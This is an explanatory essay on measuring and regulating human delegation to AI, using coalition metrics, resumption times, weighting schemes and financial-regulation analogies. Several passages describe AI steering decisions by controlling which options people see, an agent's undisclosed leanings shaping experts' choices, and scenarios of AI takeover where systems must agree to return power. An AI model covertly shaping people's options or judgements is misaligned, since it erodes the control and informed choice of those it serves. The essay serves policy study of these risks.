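In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, use social choice theory to model how people lose influence over collective decisions. Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgements into collective ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

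A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision by agreeing. It is minimal if it loses this power when any member leaves. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) gives the same definition for voting bodies. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which choices), the size of the minimal ones (how few participants are enough) and their composition (how many of those participants are people and how many are AI systems).

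Suppose three loan officers, Ana, Ben and Carla, set the lender's credit policy by majority vote. The decisive coalitions are the three pairs and the full committee. Only the pairs are minimal, because the full committee could lose a member and still win.

If an AI system takes Carla's seat, Ana and Ben are the only all-human pair. If a second AI system takes Ben's seat, Ana can win only if an AI system votes with her, and the two systems can outvote her.

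| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Every row has three minimal coalitions of two members each, so the rows differ only in the coalitions' composition. The table assumes that the AI members vote independently. If the two AI members were copies of one model and always agreed, they would decide every vote, even though only one of the three coalitions is all AI.

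### Three ways to lose influence

The committee illustrates what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain a say. People can also lose influence through disenfranchisement, when fewer of them take part. If the lender cut an all-human committee from five members to three, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three people to two. Replacing the committee with either one manager or software would reduce the size to one, so size alone doesn't show whether a person or software decides.

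The third route is agenda control, in which AI chooses the options that people consider.

The model's end state is "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices", and nobody outside that coalition can affect any result. A board of three people that decides everything unanimously is also in this state, because its only minimal coalition is the whole board. Reaching this state therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI has taken over, which again depends on who is in the coalition.

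*Arrovian juntas* examines voting systems that meet the conditions of Arrow's theorem, a classic result about ranking three or more options. If such a system must always produce a complete ranking without ties, its single minimal decisive coalition has only one member, a dictator. If the coalition had two members, they would block each other whenever they had opposite preferences, leaving the options unranked.

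In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons people might not regain control once AI has it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back. People might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be slow and expensive.

### When AI chooses the options

Suppose three hospital directors must decide which service to expand. An AI system has no vote, but it studies the options and puts two of them on the ballot.

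| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cancer care | Heart care | Maternity care |
| B | Heart care | Maternity care | Cancer care |
| C | Maternity care | Cancer care | Heart care |

If the AI shortlists cancer care and heart care, cancer care wins two to one, because A and C prefer it. Heart care beats maternity care because A and B prefer it, and maternity care beats cancer care because B and C prefer it. The AI can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the shortlist, even though the directors vote honestly and a majority supports the winner each time.

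None of the metrics reflects this if an auditor looks only at the vote, because there are still three minimal coalitions, each with two human members. The metrics would change only if the auditor counted the shortlisting as part of the decision. Expanding cancer care would then require the AI to list it and two directors to vote for it, so every minimal coalition would have three members, including the AI. The number of all-human coalitions would fall from three to zero, but the size of the minimal coalitions would rise from two to three, which could make power look more widely shared.

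Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop benchmarks that detect agenda control. Boudreaux calls this control "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options that AI leaves out.

Voters who anticipate the strategy may still be unable to stop it. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who has no vote but can propose a change to the current policy in each of several rounds, which a majority then accepts or rejects. Even though everyone knows everyone else's preferences and the voters think ahead, the setter gains "dictatorial power" if the preferences are manipulable. Roughly, this means that for any policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer.

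### Comparing and combining committees

Moon and Boudreaux argue that their metrics apply to many kinds of decisions and allow comparisons across domains. Anyone who knows the members and the voting rule can calculate the metrics for a credit committee, a hospital board or a parliament, without assigning a monetary value to a loan or a tumour.

But the results also depend on the size of the body. In the credit committee with one AI member, one of the three minimal coalitions (33%) is all human. A committee of nine with three AI members has the same proportion of AI, but it needs five votes for a majority, and only six of its 126 minimal coalitions (5%) are all human. By this measure people have far less power in the larger committee, even though its six human members can win a vote if one of them dissents, whereas Ana and Ben must agree.

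Adding the results is no more reliable. Suppose the lender has a board of nine people and a credit committee of one person and two AI systems. The board has 126 minimal coalitions and the committee has three. Across both bodies, 98% of the coalitions are all human, even though people cannot settle any credit decision without AI. Averaging the two bodies' shares gives 50%, but this treats the bodies as equally important.

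The way committees are connected matters too. Suppose a large loan needs approval from two committees, one with three people and the other with one person and two AI systems. Each committee needs two votes to approve, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 minimal coalitions that can approve the loan. None of them is all human, but any two members of the human committee can block the loan. An auditor who added or averaged the results for the separate committees would miss both facts.

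Who holds power can appear to change when an auditor examines a larger group. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) uses a related definition of a decisive group in an example about a college council. Computer science alone holds the decisive position within the School of Formal Sciences, but in the council as a whole it forms the decisive core together with mathematics. An auditor therefore could not work out who holds power in an organisation just by combining the results for each department.

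The metrics work better for tracking one body over time, which Moon and Boudreaux also recommend. If the hospital's board keeps the same size and voting rule, a fall in its all-human coalitions is easy to interpret.

### Formal power and actual influence

Few decisions in a firm go to a vote, so the decisive coalition can be hard to identify. When the lender's software refuses a loan, the coalition could be the software alone, the manager who can overrule it, or the analyst who sets its cut-off score. AI settles 900,000 individual loan decisions by itself, but two managers may settle all of the lending policy. An organisation that could choose which of these levels to report would choose the more flattering one.

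An auditor could start with records that outsiders can check, such as board rules, limits on who may sign for what, and the list of people with permission to change the software or switch it off. These records show only who is entitled to decide, so a clerk who approves everything unread would still count as a member of a coalition.

Even experts who take their decisions seriously may influence them less than the records suggest. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect. Each specialist analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

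The work involved four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the participants did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. The agent's preference also strongly affected whether they abandoned an option they had already favoured.

Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

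In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, each participant was a human coalition of one, and no AI system had the power to decide. Yet the agent's support for an option raised the chance that participants chose it by 72 percentage points, on a scale where zero would mean that the agent made no difference and 100 that it settled every choice. Accepting a defensible suggestion is not necessarily a mistake, and the trial covered only one kind of task, but its method could supplement a count of coalitions. Regulators could not get this figure from ordinary records, because someone has to randomise what the AI recommends.

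Boudreaux suggests signs that are easier to track, including how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate would be ambiguous, since it could also mean that the AI had improved.

Citizens have some influence because the state needs their work, which doesn't depend on votes or overrides. If the state stopped needing that work, they could lose this influence even while parliament remained entirely human, and the three metrics would show no change. This possibility is a large part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

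### How long a service could last without its AI

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise. Time is a natural unit for measuring this ability, and UK financial regulators already use it to set limits on disruption.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and insurers, requires a firm to set an impact tolerance for each of its important services, which is the longest disruption it could tolerate. The PRA first published this policy in March 2021 as *SS1/21 Operational resilience*. In the chapter *Impact tolerances*, it tells firms to find the point at which further disruption would threaten their own soundness, insurance customers or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. If a bank judged that financial stability would be at risk after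 five days without a service, it would have to set its tolerance at five days or less.

Every tolerance must include a time, such as 24 hours or the end of the day. A firm may add another measure, such as the value of delayed payments it can tolerate. The firm must assume that the disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. This approach would be useful for AI because a regulator could set a tolerance without first estimating how likely a system is to fail or escape control.

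The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has similar rules, aimed partly at preventing "intolerable harm" to customers. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to complete the mapping and testing they needed to stay within their tolerances. In *Operational resilience* (2026), the FCA reports good progress but recognises that many firms would struggle in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyber attack or a significant outage at a supplier. A failure at an AI provider could be such an outage.

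An impact tolerance applies to a service, regardless of who performs it. The lender could meet a 24-hour tolerance by switching to a second AI provider, without employing anyone who can assess a loan. A measure of delegation would therefore also need to include how long people would take to resume the work.

At about 1,700 working hours a year per person, replacing the AI that decides cases alone would take 88 people at the lender, 12 at the hospital and 29 at the benefits office. Suppose the lender would have to train loan officers and the hospital would have to recruit radiologists, while the benefits office has kept its former assessors in other jobs. The times below are invented.

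| Organisation | People needed | Service can last without AI | People can resume in | Second time divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 88 | 10 days | 30 days | 3 |
| Hospital | 12 | 2 days | 180 days | 90 |
| Benefits office | 29 | 8 days | 4 days | 0.5 |

A ratio above 1 means people could not take over in time. The hospital is in by far the worst position, although it needs the fewest people and delegates the fewest hours. Unlike the other candidate units, this ratio measures the need and the reserve in the same unit, as bank capital rules do. The reserve here is the ability of trained people to return to the work.

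The organisations could measure the second of these times with a drill, by switching off the AI in one department and recording how long its staff take to restore normal service. They would have to do this at a busy time to get a useful answer. The PRA similarly expects impact tolerances to hold at peak times.

Some work has no meaningful resumption time. People never examined the lender's 100 million account transactions and could not start now. The lender could still estimate how long it could safely go without those checks, which avoids guessing how many human hours they are worth.

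A strict deadline could also do harm. The PRA accepts that suspending a service may be better than continuing it, for instance when a firm cannot trust its data. If the hospital rushed out-of-practice radiologists back to work to meet a target, they might miss tumours they would have found after a few weeks of retraining.

### Why the times do not add up

A regulator can compare the hospital's 180 days with the lender's 30, but adding the three resumption times to get 214 days has no useful meaning. If all three AI systems failed on the same day, the waits would overlap, and people would have taken over at all three institutions after 180 days. Waits add up only when one has to follow another, as when the benefits office cannot assess a disability claim until the hospital has read a scan. A sum would also give a village clinic the same weight as a national health service if both needed 180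 days.

Even the longest time could be too short for a whole sector. Twenty hospitals might each plan to borrow radiologists from the others. If they all relied on one AI model and it failed, they would compete for the same people, and none could count on resuming work within 180 days.

UK regulators recognise this problem in finance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) warns that the financial system may not be resilient even if individual firms are. Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024), in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, explain that firms often rely on the same technology, so one disruption can affect many at once. The recent incidents they list include the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

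The Bank's Financial Policy Committee set a tolerance for critical payments across the whole financial system, rather than adding up the tolerances of individual firms. The system must be able to complete these payments on the day they are due, even after a severe disruption. In 2024, payments were the only service for which the committee had set a system-wide tolerance. A comparable figure for hospitals would require a test in which they all lost the same AI model on the same day.

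## Adding unlike exposures with weights

Human-equivalent hours add up, but an hour of reading cancer scans counts the same as an hour of assessing small loans. A regulator could correct this by multiplying each organisation's hours by a weight before adding them, much as bank regulators multiply assets by risk weights:

total = sum of (weight × delegated hours)

In the cases that AI decides alone, the lender has delegated 150,000 hours, the hospital 20,000 and the benefits office 50,000. Under each of the three sets of weights, a different organization has the largest weighted total.

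| Weights (lender, hospital, benefits office) | Lender | Hospital | Benefits office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | **150,000** | 20,000 | 50,000 | 220,000 |
| 1, 10, 2 | 150,000 | **200,000** | 100,000 | 450,000 |
| 1, 10, 5 | 150,000 | 200,000 | **250,000** | 600,000 |

The organisations do the same work in every row, so the weights alone determine the ranking. A regulator who gives the hospital a weight of 10 is claiming that one delegated hour of reading scans matters as much as ten delegated hours of assessing loans. A regulator who uses equal weights is also making a claim, that every delegated hour matters equally.

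The hospital ranks above the lender when its weight is more than 7.5 times the lender's. If the hospital's weight is 10, the benefits office ranks first at any weight of its own above 4. Someone could study all three organisations closely and still not know whether the right weight for a benefit claim is 3 or 5.

The choice of weights also changes the trend. If the hospital doubled its delegated hours, the total would rise by 9% with the first set of weights, 44% with the second and 33% with the third.

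### Greenhouse gases and their shared effect

Climate policy has the best-known weighted sum. Countries emit several greenhouse gases and report them as one total, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. To calculate it, they multiply the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential:

weight = heat trapped by one tonne of the gas / heat trapped by one tonne of carbon dioxide

Both amounts cover the same period after the emission, and the weight depends heavily on how long that period is. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave methane from fossil fuels a weight of about 83 over 20 years and about 30 over 100 years. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it is in the air, but it lasts only about 12 years on average. Much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so methane's weight falls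 as the period gets longer.

Suppose a gas field leaks 100 tonnes of methane and a factory emits 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If each tonne of methane counts as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the leak counts as 3,000 tonnes and the factory is the larger emitter. If the weight is 80 instead, the leak counts as 8,000 tonnes and the gas field is.

This ranking is as sensitive as the one for the lender, the hospital and the benefits office, but people disagree about much less. Both gases warm the planet, and scientists can measure how much heat each traps. The main value judgement is how far ahead to look. Governments chose 100 years for their reports under the Paris Agreement. Physics then determines the weight, but the IPCC's margin of error for the 100-year figure is more than a third in either direction, and its central estimate was only 21 in 1995.

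Even so, equal totals can have different effects. If a country emits the same amount of methane every year, the warming from it eventually levels off, because old methane breaks down about as fast as new methane arrives. But steady carbon dioxide emissions keep raising the temperature.

### Antibiotics and the standard daily dose

Health authorities add up the use of different drugs without measuring how much harm each one does. A gram may be a small dose of one antibiotic but a large dose of another, so the World Health Organization (WHO) assigns each drug a defined daily dose, the assumed average daily amount for an adult taking it for its main purpose.

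The defined daily dose is 1.5 grams for amoxicillin taken by mouth and 0.3 grams for azithromycin. A pharmacy that dispenses 1.5 kilograms of amoxicillin and 300 grams of azithromycin has therefore dispensed 1,000 daily doses of each. Authorities usually compare countries by their total daily doses per 1,000 people per day.

The doses are conventions and can be revised. Until 2019 the dose for amoxicillin was 1 gram, and raising it to 1.5 grams cut the measured use of the drug by a third without any change in prescriptions. Statisticians can correct for this by recalculating earlier years. The measure also understates treatment in countries with many young patients, because children take smaller doses.

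The main worry about antibiotics is that bacteria become resistant to them, but a count of daily doses doesn't measure that danger. It treats a day on an old, narrowly targeted penicillin the same as a day on a drug of last resort. The WHO deals with this by sorting antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve, according to how sparingly doctors should use them. In 2023, EU governments set targets to cut total use by 20% between 2019 and 2030 and to have at least 65% of it come from the Access group. These targets cover both the total and the mix without requiring anyone to decide how many days of penicillin equal one day of a last-resort drug.

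Human-equivalent hours are close to a defined daily dose, since a central body could set a standard human time for each task. A regulator could also follow the WHO in sorting delegated hours into a few classes of seriousness. If scans and benefit claims were in the upper class, the regulator would report 70,000 serious hours and 150,000 ordinary ones. This avoids arbitrary weights but does not produce a single total.

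### How banks weighted the same assets

Bank risk weights are also based on the losses banks expect on each kind of asset. Large banks may use internal models to calculate many of their own weights if their supervisors approve. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee tested whether different banks would give the same assets the same weights.

For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 international banks calculated risk-weighted assets for the same hypothetical trading portfolio. Their results varied widely. About a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors apply to banks' results, often without telling the public. A few modelling choices explained most of the variation from the banks' own models.

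The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found that average risk weights for ordinary lending varied considerably across more than 100 major banks, mostly because the banks held different assets. The Committee also had 32 banks assess the same borrowers. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. In the most extreme cases, this disagreement could lead a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10% to report 8% or 12%.

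A weighted sum depends on the sizes of the weights, not just their order. Experts might all consider a delegated hour at the hospital more serious than one at the lender, but one might give it a weight of 5 and another 50. The hospital would have 100,000 weighted hours under the first weight, fewer than the lender's 150,000, but 1,000,000 under the second.

Banks disagreed most about loans to governments. The Committee suggested this might be partly because there were few past defaults to learn from. Weights for delegation would have the same weakness, because the worst failures are likely to be rare.

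Banks also had a reason to prefer low weights, which let them lend more with the same capital. In a 2013 speech published by the BIS, Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, reported that banks' average risk weight had fallen from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011. He doubted that assets had become half as risky or that banks had become twice as good at managing the risk.

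A key aim of the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) was to reduce excessive differences between banks' weights. One of its tools is an output floor. As the Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains, when a bank uses its own models, its total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the regulators' standard weights would give.

The invented bank has 12 in capital and 135 in risk-weighted assets under the standard weights. If its own models gave risk-weighted assets of 80, it would report a ratio of 15%. The floor raises the 80 to 97.9 and lowers the ratio to 12.3%. The bank's models can still reduce its requirement, but only by a limited amount.

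The Committee planned for the floor to reach full strength in January 2027, but governments have moved away from this. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the United States has rejected the floor, which leaves the EU with difficult choices. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average rise in EU banks' risk charges at 8% once the floor applies in full in 2033. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares options for softening it and finds that making the temporary relief permanent would bring the biggest reduction by 2033. An AI regulator should expect similar pressure over any weight that costs an industry money. It would also need a set of standard weights before it could impose a floor.

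### The case for ignoring weights, and the reply

Haldane and Madouros argue in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) that complicated weights can be worse than none. The first Basel rules, in 1988, had five risk weights. By 2012, a large bank's lending models had thousands of parameters, often estimated from at most 20 to 30 years of data. With so little data for so many parameters, a model can fit chance patterns and predict badly.

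Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the crisis. Before the crisis, these 37 banks had risk-based ratios that did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their unweighted leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower.

The result was the opposite among 8,500 mostly small US banks, where risk-based ratios predicted failure and leverage ratios did not predict it to a statistically significant degree. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the leverage limit US banks already had to meet may have pushed some of them into riskier assets, or that small banks' risks may be easier to model.

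They also tested how much data a more elaborate model needs. The model combined measures of capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted it to 100 of the US banks, it predicted failures among other banks less well than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than liquidity alone. This matters for delegation because a regulator would start with hardly any recorded failures from which to estimate weights. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) addresses the same question by separating risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

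Critics reply that an unweighted limit rewards risk-taking. Haldane and Madouros accept the point and suggest giving the two ratios more equal standing.

*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) tested the criticism by comparing the 15 largest US banks, which became subject to a new leverage rule, with the next 18. After regulators settled the rule's details in 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. The covered banks had bought riskier securities, not just sold safe ones. Choi and colleagues found no similar shift in loans, and the banks' overall risk did not clearly rise, apparently because those closest to the limit also increased their capital.

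Weighted rules do not prevent such behaviour either. Money and Banking's *US regulator should raise not lower big bank capital requirements* argues that after the reforms of the early 2010s, the largest US banks learned over several years to increase their risk without a matching increase in capital.

An unweighted limit on delegated hours could push organisations to delegate more serious work. A radiologist's hour costs a hospital much more than a clerk's, so a hospital that had reached its limit would save the most money by using its permitted hours for scans and giving appointment letters back to people.

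### What could anchor the weights for delegation

Weights for delegation would be easier to defend if they reflected an effect that loans, scans and claims all have. Hours measure only the work itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as also involving a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, so the weights would have to account for those too.

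Expected harm is the candidate closest to a bank's expected losses. Suppose again that the AI gets 2% of cases wrong, and that nobody catches the mistakes in cases it decides alone. The lender then makes 18,000 mistakes a year, the hospital 800 and the benefits office 1,000. That is 0.12 mistakes per delegated hour at the lender, 0.04 at the hospital and 0.02 at the benefits office.

These rates turn the weights into claims about harm. With weights of 1, 10 and 2, the regulator is claiming that a mistake about a scan does 30 times as much harm as a mistake about a loan, and a mistake about a benefit claim does 12 times as much. With weights of 1, 10 and 5, it is claiming that scan and benefit mistakes are both 30 times as harmful as loan mistakes.

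People can investigate claims like these. UK Treasury guidance, for example, values a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 per person per year. Suppose a wrongly refused borrower loses 0.2 points for six months, or 0.1 point-years. If a wrongly refused claimant loses 1.2 points for one year, the harm is 12 times as great and the benefits office's weight should be 2. If the loss lasts two and a half years, the harm is 30 times as great and the weight should be 5. Interviews with claimants could help show which estimate is closer.

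But a regulator that knew the harm per mistake would no longer need the hours, because it could multiply the number of mistakes by the harm each one does. Estimating error rates and harms for thousands of kinds of work would be hard, and the estimates would describe an ordinary year. The regulator could learn little from them about a fault that hit many organisations at once, or about a system that escaped control.

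The number of people affected is much easier to count. But if each case concerns one person, weighting hours by the people affected per hour just gives the number of decisions again, which is 900,000 at the lender. A more useful version would count the people a fault could affect before anyone noticed it. Suppose the lender would notice a serious fault within a day, the benefits office within a month, and the hospital only after a year, when patients returned with advanced tumours.

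| Possible anchor | Lender | Hospital | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose cases AI decides in a year | **900,000** | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| People a fault would reach before anyone noticed | 2,500 | **40,000** | 4,200 |
| Expected harm a year, if scan and benefit mistakes are 30 times as harmful as loan mistakes | 18,000 | 24,000 | **30,000** |

A different organisation ranks first in each row. Governments had to choose a period over which to measure one effect of greenhouse gases, but for delegation they would have to choose the effect as well.

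Reversibility is a third candidate. The lender can reopen an application within a week, and the benefits office can pay arrears within a couple of months, but the hospital may never be able to undo the harm from a missed tumour. If the weight were the number of days needed to correct a mistake, the hospital's weight would be infinite. The regulator could set a maximum of, say, ten years, but this arbitrary figure would determine the hospital's place in the ranking.

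A score for AI projects shows another way to handle reversibility. Ivey Business School's *AI Governance Framework* rates each project from 0 to 1 on reversibility (*R*), stewardship (*S*), meaning how well someone is in charge of it, and criticality (*C*), meaning how much is at stake:

readiness = *R* + *S* + (1 − *C*)

If criticality is subtracted from 1 before the three values are added, a project with 0.3 for reversibility, 0.3 for stewardship and 0.2 for criticality scores 1.4, the same as one with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. To stop low stakes from making up for weak safeguards, the framework puts any project with 0.4 or less on both reversibility and stewardship in its red zone, whatever the total. A regulator could likewise add up delegated hours but keep a separate list of irreversible decisions.

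None of these candidates covers the gradual loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. There is no agreed measure of how much influence people lose when AI takes over an hour of loan assessment, so a regulator cannot say whether people lose more influence when it takes over an hour of work at the benefits office.

### How one weight changes an index of exposure to AI

Researchers who measure occupations' exposure to AI have already faced the problem of choosing weights that data can't determine. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) published an index in November and recalculated it with different weights. Seven AI models rated 18,796 tasks from O\*NET on whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes.

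A task counts as 1 if a general AI system could directly save the required time, and 0 if it could not. Researchers have usually given 0.5 to in-between tasks, where AI could save the time only with extra software, deeper links to an organisation's systems or the ability to interpret images. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time. If workers spend 30% of their time on directly exposed tasks and 40% on in-between tasks, the occupation scores 0.3 when the in-between tasks count as 0, and 0.7 when they count as 1.

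Mouchel and colleagues counted US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, using both their own index and a widely used benchmark from 2023.

| Weight for in-between tasks | Exposed workers, 2023 benchmark (millions) | Exposed workers, new index (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

One weight changes the new index's count of exposed workers by a factor of five and determines whether that count is higher or lower than the benchmark's. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice, because it depends on how much credit to give AI now for software that nobody has built yet.

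They also weighted the seven models' ratings, choosing the combination that best matched recorded use of Claude. About 92% of the tasks had no recorded use, so the model with the lowest ratings received just over half of the total weight. Compared with a simple average of the seven models, these weights cut the estimated number of exposed workers from 39.0 million to 30.1 million. They also shifted exposure towards better-paid occupations, where more of Claude's users work. The weights therefore reflected the habits of one company's customers, although they looked objective.

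Some findings held when the weight changed. At every weight in the table, the new index tracked recorded use across occupations better than the benchmark did. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone using such an index for policy state the choices behind it and report results under plausible alternatives.

A regulator of delegation could do the same, and some of its conclusions would not depend on the weights. If the lender, the hospital and the benefits office each increased their delegated hours by at least 10%, the weighted total would also grow by at least 10%, whatever fixed positive weights the regulator used.

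### What the Delegation Curve's 45.8 means

At least one project already publishes a single number for delegation. ThinkWright's *AI Delegation Curve* gave a score of 45.8 out of 100 for the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025. It covers nine areas: content moderation, algorithmic trading, software development, customer support, credit decisions, medical diagnostics, legal research, recruitment and education.

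ThinkWright calls the score a composite estimate of AI's influence and of how much work people delegate. It warns against reading the score as a share of all human decisions, so the score does not mean that AI makes 45.8% of them. The warning is easy to miss because the short description on the same page still refers to the percentage of consequential decisions that people delegate to AI. Svelte Themes' *Delegation Curve*, which reproduces another version of the project's description, also presents the score as a percentage of decisions.

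ThinkWright collects several indicators for each area, such as automated enforcement rates and surveys of adoption, and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100. Percentages stay as they are, but converting a count requires choosing a maximum. If regulators had approved 1,200 medical AI products, the indicator would be 60 with a maximum of 2,000 and 40 with a maximum of 3,000. The area's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the overall score is a weighted average of the areas.

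This method combines different kinds of quantities. If a survey found that 90% of lawyers use AI, and a platform reported that software alone makes 90% of its moderation decisions, both indicators would be 90, but only the platform's figure measures delegation. ThinkWright prefers direct evidence of delegated work, but acknowledges that its figures for hiring, medicine, law and education still rely more on surveys and other indirect measures.

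An average also hides how delegation is distributed across areas. If the nine areas had equal weights, a score of 45.8 could mean that every area scored 45.8, or that four scored 100 and the other five about 2. A rise of 8.1 points could come from an equal rise in every area or from a 73-point rise in one.

A project description reproduced on Svelte Themes compares the Delegation Curve to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Keeling Curve needs no weights because it tracks the concentration of one gas. The Delegation Curve is more like a stock market index, which can show a rise or fall without measuring a natural quantity. ThinkWright can recalculate past scores when its method changes. It also publishes its data, formulas and weights, so others can check whether a rise still appears with different weights.

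They would also have to check which areas the score leaves out, because an omitted area has a weight of zero. The lender's work would fall under credit decisions and the hospital's under medical diagnostics. None of the nine areas covers welfare payments, so the benefits office could hand every claim to AI without changing the score.

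## Setting a limit on the measured quantity

Nobody has to act when a published score such as the Delegation Curve rises. A regulator that wanted to limit delegation would have to decide who reports the figure, which records it comes from, who checks it and what happens when the limit is reached. How high to set the limit is a separate and largely political question.

### From a measurement to a rule

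For the lender, the regulator could publish a standard human time of 10 minutes per loan application. If the lender counted 900,000 applications in its logs that AI alone had decided, it would report 150,000 delegated hours. An auditor would compare the number of applications with the AI provider's bills, then examine a sample of the applications that people supposedly reviewed to see whether anyone studied them. If the lender were over the limit, it would have a fixed period to submit a plan for getting back under it, as an undercapitalised US bank does.

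Financial authorities are a long way from such a system. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports a survey of the Board's members, mostly national financial authorities. Of the 28 that replied, a large majority collect data on AI, most often by surveying firms, which can usually decline to take part. Fewer than half collect data every year, and none do so more often. If reporting were annual, a lender that doubled its delegated hours just after reporting could stay over the limit for almost a year before its supervisor found out.

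The authorities also lack a shared definition of AI. Some use an international definition, some have written their own, and a few have none.

The Financial Stability Board suggests indicators that authorities can use, including inventories of AI applications sorted by importance, the degree of automated decision-making, the number of critical services that depend on one AI provider, and the time a firm would need to switch providers. Where direct data are hard to get, authorities can use substitutes such as patents and job advertisements. The Board does not combine the indicators into a total or set a limit on any of them.

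A shorter report might be more practical. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) suggests that firms list which models they use, where the models run and what they do, along with major updates and incidents. Supervisors could then look for firms that rely on the same models. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) also proposes direct links that would let a supervisor's AI system query a firm's. A regulator with such a link could send the lender 1,000 invented loan applications and count the decisions that no person had examined.

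Audits cost money and need skilled staff. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system. They describe supervisors as being in an "arms race" with the firms they oversee and competing with those firms for scarce AI experts. They also warn that a rule is unlikely to be credible if enforcement rarely succeeds or penalties are trivial.

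### Four forms of limit

The accuracy a regulator needs depends on what follows from the figure.

| Form | What happens | What the regulator must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | The organisation may not delegate more | The exact level, well enough to defend it in court |
| Trigger for scrutiny | The regulator investigates | The approximate level, or how fast it is growing |
| Minimum human role | A particular decision needs people to take part | Whether people really take part |
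| Disclosure only | The public sees the figure | The same thing in the same way every year |

A hard cap requires the most precise measurement. Because estimates of human working time are uncertain, the lender's true figure could be anywhere from 65,000 to 345,000 hours. Nobody could say with confidence whether the lender was over a cap of 120,000 hours. Standard times would produce a single figure, but the lender would then dispute the standard times.

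The cap could also cause trouble when the lender reached it. At its current rate, the lender would use up 120,000 hours by mid-October. It would then have to turn away the year's last 180,000 applications or find 88 loan officers for about ten weeks. Danielsson similarly argues that firms come to depend on their AI systems, so switching them off in an emergency might do more damage than leaving them on. A regulator could soften the cap by giving the lender time to comply, but the excess would continue in the meantime.

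If exceeding the limit triggers an inspection, a wrong figure leads to an unnecessary inspection or a missed one. The regulator can also base the trigger on percentage growth, because an error in the standard human time would not distort it. Legal thresholds for training compute already work as triggers.

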